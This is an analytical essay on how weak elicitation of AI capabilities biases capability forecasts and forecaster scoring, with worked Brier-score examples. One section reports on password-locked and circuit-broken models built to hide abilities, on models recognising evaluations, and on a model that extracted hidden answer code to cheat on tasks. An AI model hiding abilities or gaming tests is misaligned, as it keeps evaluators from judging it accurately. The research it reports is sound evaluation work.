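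The practice tasks form a *development set*, which the tester keeps separate from the *test set* used for the final score. The separation matters because a tester who keeps adjusting a scaffold will eventually fit it to the practice tasks. For example, a tester might add special code for a website that the browsing tool displays badly. The agent would then do better on tasks involving that website without becoming better at browsing in general.

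The tester runs the agent on the development set, finds the most important causes of failure, works on them, and repeats this until no major type of failure is left, or until the five biggest causes have been dealt with and new ones are appearing. The agent attempts the test set only after this. The tester can still deal with spurious failures there by rerunning the task, by correcting the mistake and letting the agent continue, or by counting the run as a success, but real failures still count as failures.

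METR also warns that elicitation is probably poor if the agent often fails easy tasks, and that the tester may have fitted the scaffold too closely to the development set if the agent does much better there than on the test set. A tester's decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score, since a developer could use such decisions to make a dangerous model look safe. At the end, the tester declares that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to improve it.

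METR calls these recommendations informed guesses, and it had not run a full evaluation by this method when it wrote them. Deciding which failures are spurious also takes judgment. A METR researcher who discussed the o1 tests called the criteria for a spurious failure rather broad, and estimated that a little effort would have fixed about half of the failures that met them in experiments with earlier models.

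Suppose an agent fails 100 of 200 tasks and 70 of those failures look spurious. Counting all 70 as successes raises its score from 50% to 85%. If a little more work would fix only half of them, users would soon reach 67.5%, which is well above the original score and well below the corrected one. The corrected score also counts successes that never happened, so it is weaker evidence that the model can do those tasks than recorded successes would be.

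### Scaffolds built for older models

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its team had built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models under the same conditions. With this scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42%, while its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 51%. About a week after the team published the result, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team checked, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives a score of 78%.

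The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. A tester using CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold, would have found Anthropic's new model 9 points worse than the old one, while a tester using Claude Code would have found it more than 35 points better.

The team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, but that can't be the full explanation, because the earlier Sonnet 4 also improved, from 33% to 47%. The team also suggested that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

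Carlini also found faults in the grading. The team accepted eight answers that its software had rejected and dropped a task that nobody could complete because a dataset had gone offline, which raised the score from 78% to 95%. Few people had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because most agents didn't get far enough to run into them. A benchmark may therefore seem sound when forecasters write their questions, but start to reject correct answers as models approach the predicted score.

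No single scaffold is likely to suit every model. In preliminary measurements, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better with the simple ReAct loop and GPT-5 with Triframe, which METR first developed for o1-preview. The UK's AI Security Institute says current elicitation methods are inconsistent and often transfer poorly between models or tasks. A tester with a few days to study a new model will usually start from whatever worked on the last one.

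### Token budgets

Testers limit how many tokens an agent can use because long runs are expensive and a common limit makes models easier to compare. These limits are based on the assumption that a larger budget would barely change the result. AISI says this was usually true until recently, but the previous section described large gains from raising the limit on hacking tasks. One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

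Published tests often allow models far fewer tokens than McFadyen and colleagues did in their experiments. They report typical budgets of 64,000 tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam and 1 million per problem on FrontierMath, which they raised to 5 million and 10 million. They also warn that a score can stop rising because the agent has reached a limit on turns or time. A tester who raises only the token budget might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model cannot do better.

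AISI's estimates imply that a task ten times as long needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so testers have to keep raising the token budget as models improve.

Sometimes testers keep a low limit deliberately. AISI caps its shorter hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens and acknowledges that this cap and its simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The capped figure is useful for comparing models with each other, but not for estimating the longest task a model can do.

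### Testers who cannot fine-tune

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use an unfamiliar tool or stop it from refusing a task. METR's guidelines ask for at least some fine-tuning, partly because a developer could otherwise train a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Outside testers often have only an API, which lets them send prompts and receive answers.

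When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), and a guide to setting up Codex for testing. This is much more than an ordinary user gets, but METR's list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include fine-tuning.

Testers don't always make full use of a model's weights when they have them. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, but METR made only a moderate effort to draw out its abilities. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that, surprisingly, R1's step-by-step reasoning did not make it significantly better than DeepSeek-V3 at AI research tasks. METR said it could not tell with confidence whether the results reflected everything R1 could do.

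Nobody can say how much of an ordinary model's ability a method such as fine-tuning has recovered, because nobody knows the model's full ability. Researchers get around this by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They measure the full ability with the password, then see how close a tester gets without it. METR's guidelines suggest trying out an evaluation on such a "password-locked" model.

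Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *The Elicitation Game*. They built ordinary password-locked models, as well as harder-to-unlock ones made with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when the password is missing. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities with prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which changes the signals inside the network while it runs.

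Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques also helped. They recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

These results show that a model can have an ability that reasonable prompts fail to bring out, so a tester who only uses prompts may miss it. They don't show how often this happens by accident. The researchers put the ability behind a single lock, which a small amount of training may remove. An ordinary model that fails a long programming task may instead need better tools, more tokens and a way to keep track of its work, and fine-tuning on a few examples won't supply all of these. The circuit-broken models, on the other hand, could make elicitation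 look harder than it usually is, because they were designed to resist it and most models aren't. So the share of a hidden ability that a method recovers in these experiments is a poor estimate of what it would recover from a newly released model.

### Models that recognize or exploit the test

A model may perform worse when it recognizes that it is in a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are starting to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Neither observation shows that a model held back. If a model did hold back, evaluators could mistake its failures for inability, and giving it more time or tokens might not reveal the ability.

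Cheating made it hard for METR to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model exploited faults in the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with ReAct. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the runs with cheating as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data on several of the longest tasks.

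METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research work. A forecast of a horizon of at least 24 hours would have been wrong under METR's usual rule but right under the other two. Better elicitation alone would not settle which rule was correct.

### A few testers and many users

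Even a skilled team can try only a limited number of ideas in a few days. Suppose each new idea has a 1% chance of unlocking some ability, independently of the others. A team that tries 20 ideas has about an 18% chance of finding at least one that works. If users try 1,000 ideas over the following months, their chance is almost 100%. Many users will try similar things, but even if only 100 of their ideas are distinct, the chance is about 63%.

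Users also know things that testers don't. Carlini's tip about Opus 4.5 came from outside the team that ran CORE-Bench, and the team had not expected the choice of scaffold to matter so much. Developers can narrow the gap by giving testers advantages that users won't have, such as fine-tuning or a model that does not refuse. These advantages have to make up for the much larger number of people who will try the model later.

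Independent testers may evaluate a model only after its release, or not at all. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may lead METR to measure a model some time after release or skip it entirely. Without independent results, a forecaster may have only the developer's own figures.

### Old models in new papers

Academic researchers can spend months on their tests, but by the time a paper appears, it often describes an old model. In their audit of 18,574 papers, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models that researchers tested with the best public model available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many measures of ability into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could place on the scale, the median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and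 Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates, so the audit had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates tend to use newer models, or both, so the lower figure isn't necessarily right for the whole literature. On either figure, the models researchers tested were behind the best public model.

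Part of the lag comes from researchers testing a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the stronger GPT-4o was already available. The audit can't show why they made these choices, but cost and slow publication are plausible reasons.

Few papers describe the elicitation in enough detail for a reader to correct for it. Among papers on reasoning models, only about a fifth of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts said whether reasoning was on or off. This setting can matter a lot on problems that take several steps, as early results on step-by-step prompting showed. About half of the abstracts also stated conclusions about "AI" in general, so someone reading only the abstract might not realize how narrow the test was.

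Small disadvantages can add up. In an example from Gringras and Salahshoor, nine aspects of a test each preserve 90% of a model's performance, which leaves only 39% if their effects are independent. They note that the figure is only an illustration, because real effects interact and more computation can make up for some missing scaffolding. They did not repeat any of the tests with stronger models, and some of the reported failures may still occur.

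A paper about AI abilities can be out of date for forecasters on the day it appears. Suppose a 2026 paper finds that "AI" fails at medical diagnosis, having tested GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search. A forecaster who takes this as the state of the art in 2026 will attach an old result to a recent date, which makes progress look slower than it was. The forecaster will also mistake a score obtained without these aids for the limit of the model's ability, and will probably underestimate the next model. Using the test date instead of the publication date would reduce the first error, but most papers don't give the test date.

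## How do weak tests distort a forecaster's track record?

When a test misses something a model can do, the resolver records a "no" that should have been a "yes". The opposite error also happens, for example when a model has memorized the answers. Weak elicitation causes only the first kind of error, so it favors forecasters who expect little of new models. The size of this advantage depends on how often tests miss an ability and when the forecasts are scored. The forecasters and probabilities in the worked examples below are invented.

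### One question, scored twice

Suppose two forecasters predict whether a new model will reach 70% on some benchmark. Forecaster A gives this a 15% chance and Forecaster B a 70% chance. At release the model's best score is below 70%, so the answer is no. Nine months later, a new scaffold takes the same model past 70%, and the answer becomes yes.

| | Forecast | Brier score at release | Brier score nine months later |
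|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 15% | 0.15² = 0.0225 | 0.85² = 0.7225 |
| Forecaster B | 70% | 0.70² = 0.49 | 0.30² = 0.09 |

Lower scores are better, so A is far ahead at release and far behind nine months later, although neither forecast changed.

When an outcome changes from no to yes, the Brier score of a forecast p changes by (1 − p)² − p², which equals 1 − 2p. A's score gets worse by 0.70 and B's gets better by 0.40. In a record of 20 questions, this correction would worsen A's average relative to B's by 1.10/20, or 0.055.

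A single question provides little evidence of which forecaster is better, since events with a 15% chance sometimes happen. Weak tests distort a track record more when they affect many questions in the same way.

### Calibration

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if the events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 400 possible successes a 70% chance, and 280 eventually happen. If a quarter of those 280 have not yet come to light when someone scores the forecasts, the record shows only 210 successes out of 400, or 52.5%, and the forecaster looks overconfident.

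With only 30 such forecasts, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about 8 points. A shortfall of 17.5 points is about twice that, so a careful reader might well conclude that the forecaster is biased.

The same tests do much less harm to the reputation of someone who gives low probabilities. If the tests miss a quarter of successes, events with a 90% chance appear to happen 67.5% of the time, and events with a 10% chance appear to happen 7.5% of the time. Few people would notice the second error, which is 2.5 points compared with 22.5 for the first.

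Hidden successes also worsen the forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 after a yes and 0.49 after a no, so the 400 forecasts average 0.21 on the eventual outcomes and 0.28 on the early ones. Someone who knows nothing about AI could answer 50% to every question and average 0.25 in both cases, so early scoring makes a well-calibrated forecaster look worse than that person.

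### Forecasting the testers

The Brier score is *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they actually believe. But the score uses the recorded outcome, so forecasters do best by stating how likely they think the predicted outcome is to be recorded.

If a yes will appear in the record with probability r, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

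r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

This is lowest when p = r. Let q be the chance that the model can do the task, and let h be the share of successes still hidden at scoring time. If there are no false successes, r = q(1 − h). A forecaster who believes q is 70% and h is 25% will do best by forecasting 52.5%.

Meteorologists have the same problem, because their instruments and observers also miss things. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that when observations contain errors, proper scoring rules reward good forecasts of the observations instead of the truth, and can favor the forecaster who is worse at predicting the truth. Here, the forecaster who says 52.5% scores better on the early record, averaging 0.249 against 0.280 for the one who says 70%. On the eventual outcomes, the forecaster who says 70% scores better, averaging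 0.210 against 0.241.

Ferro adds that a change in the quality of observations can mask a real change in forecasting performance. If testers get less time with each new model, a forecaster could get better at judging models over several years without their scores improving.

Forecasters who get quick feedback will learn to predict what the testers will do. Someone who knows which scaffold a testing team uses, how many tokens it allows and whether it will test a new model before the deadline may outscore a forecaster who understands the model better. Readers then can't tell whether a forecast of 52.5% comes from someone who thinks the model has a 52.5% chance of having the ability and trusts the tests, or from someone who thinks the chance is 70% but doesn't trust the tests.

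Prediction markets on AI models reward forecasters who know the settlement rules. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) explains that the "best AI model" markets on Kalshi and Polymarket both depend on the text leaderboard of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' comparisons of their answers. For December 2026, Kalshi checks the leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the 31st and Polymarket at noon, and the two break ties differently. Kalshi's contracts name individual models, while Polymarket's name companies. In October, Google won on Polymarket, but every Kalshi contract settled as a no because none of the three models Kalshi listed came first.

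PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) quotes a Kalshi user who thought the odds were wrong because the leaderboard race was close. These markets publish their rules, so nobody is cheating, but a trader who makes money on them has shown skill at predicting a leaderboard.

Forecasting platforms have distorted forecasts in other ways too. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to misstate their probabilities by awarding money only to the top few places. Changing the scoring rule can fix such problems, but every proper rule rewards accurate forecasts of whatever outcome the resolver records, so forecasters would still have an incentive to predict the results of weak tests.

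### Forecasts based on past scores

Many forecasts extend a trend in the scores of earlier models. Weak tests affect both the earlier scores and the score that decides the question, so the errors may cancel.

Write O for a model's release score, C for its ceiling (the best score any permitted method would give) and G for its elicitation gap, so that O = C − G. Number three successive models 1, 2 and 3. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two release scores predicts

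F = 2O₂ − O₁ = (2C₂ − C₁) − (2G₂ − G₁).

If the ceilings really do rise in a straight line, C₃ = 2C₂ − C₁, and the forecast misses by

O₃ − F = (2G₂ − G₁) − G₃.

The ceilings cancel, so the forecast error depends only on the gap, which is how far the release tests underestimate each model. If the gap is 20 points for all three models, the error is 40 − 20 − 20 = 0, because the forecaster and the tests both underestimate every model by 20 points. If the gap falls from 20 points to 5 for the third model, the error is 40 − 20 − 5 = 15. The release score is then 15 points above the forecast, even though the forecaster was right about the trend in ability.

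The table follows this forecaster through six models, with the drop at the fourth. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Ceiling | Gap | Release score | Forecast | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 | | |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 30 | | |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 | None |
| 4 | 70 | 5 | 65 | 50 | 15 too low |
| 5 | 80 | 5 | 75 | 90 | 15 too high |
| 6 | 90 | 5 | 85 | 85 | None |

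One improvement in testing causes two errors in opposite directions. The forecaster first predicts too low a score because they don't expect the jump, then predicts too high a score because they mistake the jump for faster progress, even though ability rose by 10 points each time. Fitting the trend line to more of the earlier models would make the second error smaller but spread it over more forecasts.

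A gap that shrinks steadily causes no error in this method. If it goes from 20 to 15 to 10, the error is 30 − 20 − 10 = 0, because the line already includes the improvement in testing. Errors arise when the gap departs from its trend, as when testers adopt a much better scaffold or raise their token budget tenfold. The gap can also widen suddenly. CORE-Bench's standard scaffold gave Claude Opus 4.5 a lower score than its predecessor, so a forecaster who had extended a rising trend would have predicted too high a score.

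These errors can greatly worsen a forecaster's score on yes-or-no questions. Suppose the question is whether model 4 will reach 60%. The forecaster expects 50%, with a standard error of 5 points, so they put the chance at about 2%. The model scores 65%, and the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the gap had stayed at 20 points, the model would have scored 50% and the Brier score would have been almost zero.

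The same error appears if the release score matches the forecast but someone later replaces it with a higher one. Suppose model 4 scores 50% at release, as predicted, and reaches 65% nine months later with a new scaffold. A resolver who uses the 65% is judging a forecast based on release scores against a later score. A fair comparison would require testing models 1 to 3 with the new scaffold too. Their scores might rise by different amounts, since better elicitation tends to help stronger models more, as in AISI's hacking tests.

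### Models that nobody tests again

Later scores exist only for models that someone tests again. An early finding that a model can't do a task is therefore more likely to be overturned if the model is popular, because popular models are retested many times and others not at all.

Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, examined every entry on two public SWE-bench leaderboards as of September 18, 2025. The leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified had 133 entries, and the one for SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of 300 tasks, had 79. Each entry reports the result of one system, usually a scaffold built around one or more models. On Lite, at least 16 entries used Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 14 used GPT-4o alone, but only one used Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

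That single entry solved 48.0% of the tasks. The best of the many Claude 3.5 Sonnet entries solved 48.3%, although their median was only 41%. The older model therefore looks slightly better than its successor when judged by its best entry, but 7 points worse when judged by a typical one. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds differ, but it shows how much a model can gain from many people working on it. The best of many results also benefits more from random error than a single result does.

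People can also lose interest in a whole benchmark. When Martinez and Franch counted entries, the newest one on Lite was almost three months old, while people were still adding entries to Verified. A prediction that some later model would reach 65% on Lite could still be scored as false simply because nobody submitted a result.

Tornado records have a similar bias, because a tornado is recorded only if somebody sees it and reports it. Potvin, Broyles and colleagues estimated in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias* (2019) that people reported only about 45% of the tornadoes in the central United States between 1975 and 2016. The figure was over 90% within 5 km of a city of more than 100,000 people, but below 70% at 20 to 25 km. A forecaster who covered only the countryside would seem to raise too many false alarms, because some of the tornadoes they correctly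 predicted would go unreported.

Weak tests can make a forecaster who specializes in less popular models look worse than an equally good one who covers famous models. Suppose two well-calibrated forecasters give 70% to every question. One covers famous models, with 5% of successes still hidden at scoring time, and the other covers obscure models, with 40% still hidden. Their observed success rates are 66.5% and 42%, and their average Brier scores are 0.224 and 0.322. Both would have scored 0.210 on the eventual outcomes. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) makes the general point that a proper score doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of forecasters when their forecasts are checked against observations with different amounts of noise.

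People also choose what to re-test partly based on the first result. Low scores attract attention, as GPT-4 Turbo's did on CyberSecEval 2. Few people will spend weeks trying to improve a score that already meets the predicted threshold, and a higher score wouldn't change the answer to a yes-or-no question.

### Why "cannot" predictions only lose credit

If a question has no deadline and the recorded successes are sound, its outcome can change from no to yes but never back. After the model's release, the score of any forecast below 50% can therefore only get worse, while the score of any forecast above 50% can only improve.

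For example, a sceptic might forecast a 20% chance of success on each of 100 such questions, and an optimist 60%. The table shows their average Brier scores as the number of successes rises.

| Successes recorded so far | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The sceptic is well ahead after 20 successes, level after 40 and behind after 50. If the final number is 30, the sceptic was the better forecaster all along, but we can only find out that the successes have stopped by waiting. Each month without a new success makes the sceptic's view more plausible but doesn't improve the sceptic's score.

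Comparing records of different ages is therefore misleading. A forecaster who began this year has mostly fresh questions, on which low probabilities still look good, while one who began three years ago has questions whose first answers other people have had time to overturn. The effect disappears if the question sets a deadline, because a no is final once the deadline passes. Better elicitation never helps the sceptic's score, but the sceptic regains lost credit if a success turns out to be false, for instance because the answers had leaked.

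Statisticians meet the same difficulty when a study ends before every event has happened. A customer who is still with a company when the study ends may leave the following week. A common way to calculate a Brier score from such data is to give extra weight to the cases that researchers observed for long enough, so that they stand in for the others. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, showed that this fails when the end of observation can be predicted from a case's own features. This is true of AI models because the release date determines how long a model has been re-tested. A model released last month has had one month of re-testing. Kvamme and Borgan proposed a version of the score that remains valid because it uses the known cut-off times directly. It would suit forecasts of when somebody will publish a success, but it can't account for an ability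 that nobody has found.

### Do the errors average out?

A forecaster's record contains many questions, so it is natural to hope that the mistakes will cancel. Some of them do. If a and b are two forecasts of the same event and z is the recorded outcome, the difference between their Brier scores is

(a − z)² − (b − z)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2z).

The right-hand side has no z² term, so errors in z that average zero don't affect the comparison in the long run. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proved this for a family of scores that includes squared error. They applied the result to forecasts of economic growth, which governments measure imperfectly and revise for years. More accurate growth figures made it easier to show that forecasts issued one quarter ahead beat those issued earlier.

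Their proof requires the recorded outcome to be unbiased, given what people knew when they made the forecasts. Nobody should be able to predict which way the record will err. Weak elicitation fails this condition because its errors always turn a yes into a no. If it lowers the average of z by d, the comparison moves by 2d(a − b) against whichever forecaster gave the higher probability, and adding more questions does not shrink this average shift.

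Scoring more questions can make a misleading result look more reliable. Suppose one forecaster's probabilities are always 15 percentage points above the other's, and weak tests hide a success on 10 of every 100 questions. This shifts the average difference between their scores by 2 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.03 per question. If the questions are independent and the outcomes split roughly evenly, random variation in that average is about 0.03 after 25 questions, 0.015 after 100 and 0.0075 after 400. The shift is therefore hard to distinguish from luck at first, but after 400 questions it is four times the random variation. A statistical test could then favor the wrong forecaster with high confidence.

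Snow gauges, for example, err in one direction because wind makes them catch too little snow. *The potential for uncertainty in Numerical Weather Prediction model verification* (Buisán, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compared a weather model's forecasts with ordinary gauges and better-sheltered reference gauges at seven sites over two winters. At Weissfluhjoch in Switzerland, the model predicted about 20% too little precipitation in one winter, but its total matched the ordinary gauge almost perfectly. At Haukeliseter in Norway, the model agreed well with the reference gauge in one winter but seemed to predict too much against the ordinary one. More days of data from the ordinary gauges would not have corrected either impression.

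Errors that are equally common in both directions can also distort scores on yes-or-no questions. Suppose the resolver gets 10% of outcomes wrong, whether the true answer is yes or no. Events that really happen 90% of the time will appear to happen 82% of the time, and events that happen 10% of the time will appear to happen 18% of the time. This favors cautious forecasters over confident ones who are right.

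Forecasts of the score itself are even more vulnerable to measurement error if they are stated as a median or a range. Hoga and Dimitriadis proved that even unbiased errors can change how such forecasts rank, and that the correct ranking is guaranteed only if the recorded score equals the true one.

Errors from weak tests can reasonably be expected to cancel between two forecasters in one case, when the tests lower the success rate by the same amount on every question and both forecasters give the same probability on average. Early scoring can then compare how well they tell likely successes from unlikely ones. It still can't fairly compare someone who generally expects a lot from new models with someone who generally expects little, which is often the comparison people want.

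### Correcting for hidden successes

If someone knew how often tests miss a success, they could correct the scores. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula for this. When there are no false successes, a recorded no keeps its usual score, S₀, and a recorded yes gets

(S₁ − hS₀) / (1 − h),

where S₁ is the usual score for a yes and h is again the share of successes that are hidden.

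With h = 25%, a 70% forecast still scores 0.49 for a no, but scores (0.09 − 0.25 × 0.49)/0.75 = −0.043 for a yes. The negative score compensates for successes wrongly recorded as failures. If 52.5% of outcomes are recorded as successes, the forecast averages 0.21, the same as it would on the true outcomes. A 52.5% forecast now averages 0.241, so the 70% forecaster correctly ranks ahead again.

The correction makes scores noisier. In this example, the difference between the scores for a yes and a no grows from 0.40 to 0.53, and it would grow further if more successes were hidden. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, proposed a less noisy alternative, which averages the usual scores for a yes and a no, weighted by how likely each is to be true given the record. Here, a recorded no leaves a 37% chance that the model has the ability.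 A 70% forecast would get 0.37 × 0.09 + 0.63 × 0.49, or about 0.34, for a no and the usual 0.09 for a yes. But to calculate the 37%, the resolver needs to know how likely it was, before the test, that the model had the ability, which is what the forecasters disagree about.

Both methods need a value for h, and a wrong value creates a new distortion. If the resolver assumes 40% when the truth is 25%, a forecaster scores best under Liu and Chen's formula by saying 87.5% when the real chance is 70%. If the resolver assumes 10%, the best answer is about 58%. A single value is also unlikely to suit every model. For example, when Buisán and colleagues applied one standard correction to all their snow gauges, the correction added too much at Weissfluhjoch and too little at Haukeliseter.

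Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates without knowing the true outcomes, by checking how often several independent reports agree. This method would be risky for AI tests because testers tend to use similar scaffolds and budgets. They may all miss the same ability, and their agreement would then count as a sign of accuracy.

### When early scoring does no harm

Early scoring is fair when the question is about the release score. For example, "Will the developer report at least 70% in its launch announcement?" has a final answer on launch day. If a scaffold takes the model past 70% nine months later, Forecaster A's score of 0.0225 should stand. The Arena markets work the same way because they resolve on who leads a particular leaderboard at a set hour. A good record on such questions is evidence of skill at predicting release scores, but only indirect evidence of skill at predicting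 what people will eventually get a model to do.

A resolver can also settle a question as soon as a model soundly passes the threshold, because better elicitation can't undo a success. But if the resolver settles every yes at once and leaves every no open, the record will contain only successes for a while, which makes optimistic forecasters look more accurate than they are. Scoring all the questions from the same period together avoids this.

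Resolving a prediction as "no" at release is fairly safe when the elicitation was thorough. If the tests would miss an ability only 2% of the time, well-calibrated 70% forecasts would have an average Brier score of 0.216 at release instead of 0.210, a difference too small to matter in most comparisons. However, it is hard to know whether the miss rate is that low.

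## What happened when published forecasts were scored?

Four sets of forecasts made in late 2024 and early 2025 can now be scored. Three predicted benchmark scores for a stated date, and the fourth predicted the year in which an AI model would outperform a team of virologists. None named a model, so a new model could make them come true, and gains in an old model after its release matter less than in the invented examples above. Elicitation mainly affects these forecasts by changing the score a forecaster starts from and the score a resolver accepts at the end.

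### Separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) give two SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured 33% with their own simple scaffold and took 62.2% from the best public scaffold known to use the model. Because the scores were so far apart, they made two forecasts for January 2026, a weak one for models in a simple scaffold and a strong one for models in the best scaffolds.

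Their method has two steps. They first drew a straight line through the leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, the site now called Arena, to predict a rating from a release date:

rating = a × date + b.

They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score from a rating:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c × rating + d))).

The curve is steep in the middle and flattens near 0% and 100%. It was fitted to every model with available scores, while the line was fitted only to models that beat everything released before them.

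Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods of this kind on 38 models whose scores were already known. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. For leading models, the method above had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Replacing the Arena rating with a summary of several benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2, but not every leading model had the necessary scores. Some test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

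The researchers made a weak and a strong forecast for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. For the weak forecast, they ran 17 models with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped each run at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For the strong forecast, they added the best scores from public leaderboards. They made only one forecast for RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. METR supplied the models' RE-Bench scores and had put little work into eliciting their best performance.

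The outcomes in the table are the best results that Epoch AI lists for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Weak forecast | Strong forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The strong forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, which is within the method's usual error. The weak forecast can be checked against a late-2025 model in a simple scaffold. The SWE-bench team runs models in mini-SWE-agent, which it describes as a simple loop with a command line and no other tools. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports that the best score in this scaffold was 76.8%, by Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released the model in November 2025, so the score counts for a January forecast even though the test took place in February. The weak forecast of 54% was therefore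 about 23 points too low.

The two forecasts imply that weak and strong elicitation would still be 33 points apart in January 2026. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with weak elicitation and 80.9% with strong, a gap of only 4 points. If the gap had stayed at 33 points, the weak score would have been about 48%, and the weak forecast would have been 6 points too high, as the strong one was. Pimpale and colleagues therefore underestimated how well models would soon do without an elaborate scaffold, but not how high the best scores on this benchmark would be.

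Developers had begun to train models for this kind of work. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude 4* that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% with only a command line and a file editor, nearly the same tools that Pimpale and colleagues had provided.

However, some of the 23 points may come from mini-SWE-agent being a better simple scaffold, because the limit of 50 messages may have held scores down more than mini-SWE-agent's limits do. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* compares models in mini-SWE-agent and two fuller scaffolds. Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79% in all three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76% in its best scaffold and 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent, which is still well above the forecast.

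A bad enough setup could reverse this conclusion. In one result on Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which uses a small subset of the tasks, GPT-5 scored 12% at medium reasoning. OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on the larger test, according to There's An AI For That, a site that collects scores. Anyone who took 12% as typical of weak elicitation would conclude that the 54% forecast was far too high.

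Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 90%. Their strong forecast was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That was close, since Inside Job's April 2026 list has Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. Their weak forecast of January 2028 was at least 16 months too late, because Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% in mini-SWE-agent by September 2026, according to the testing company Vals AI.

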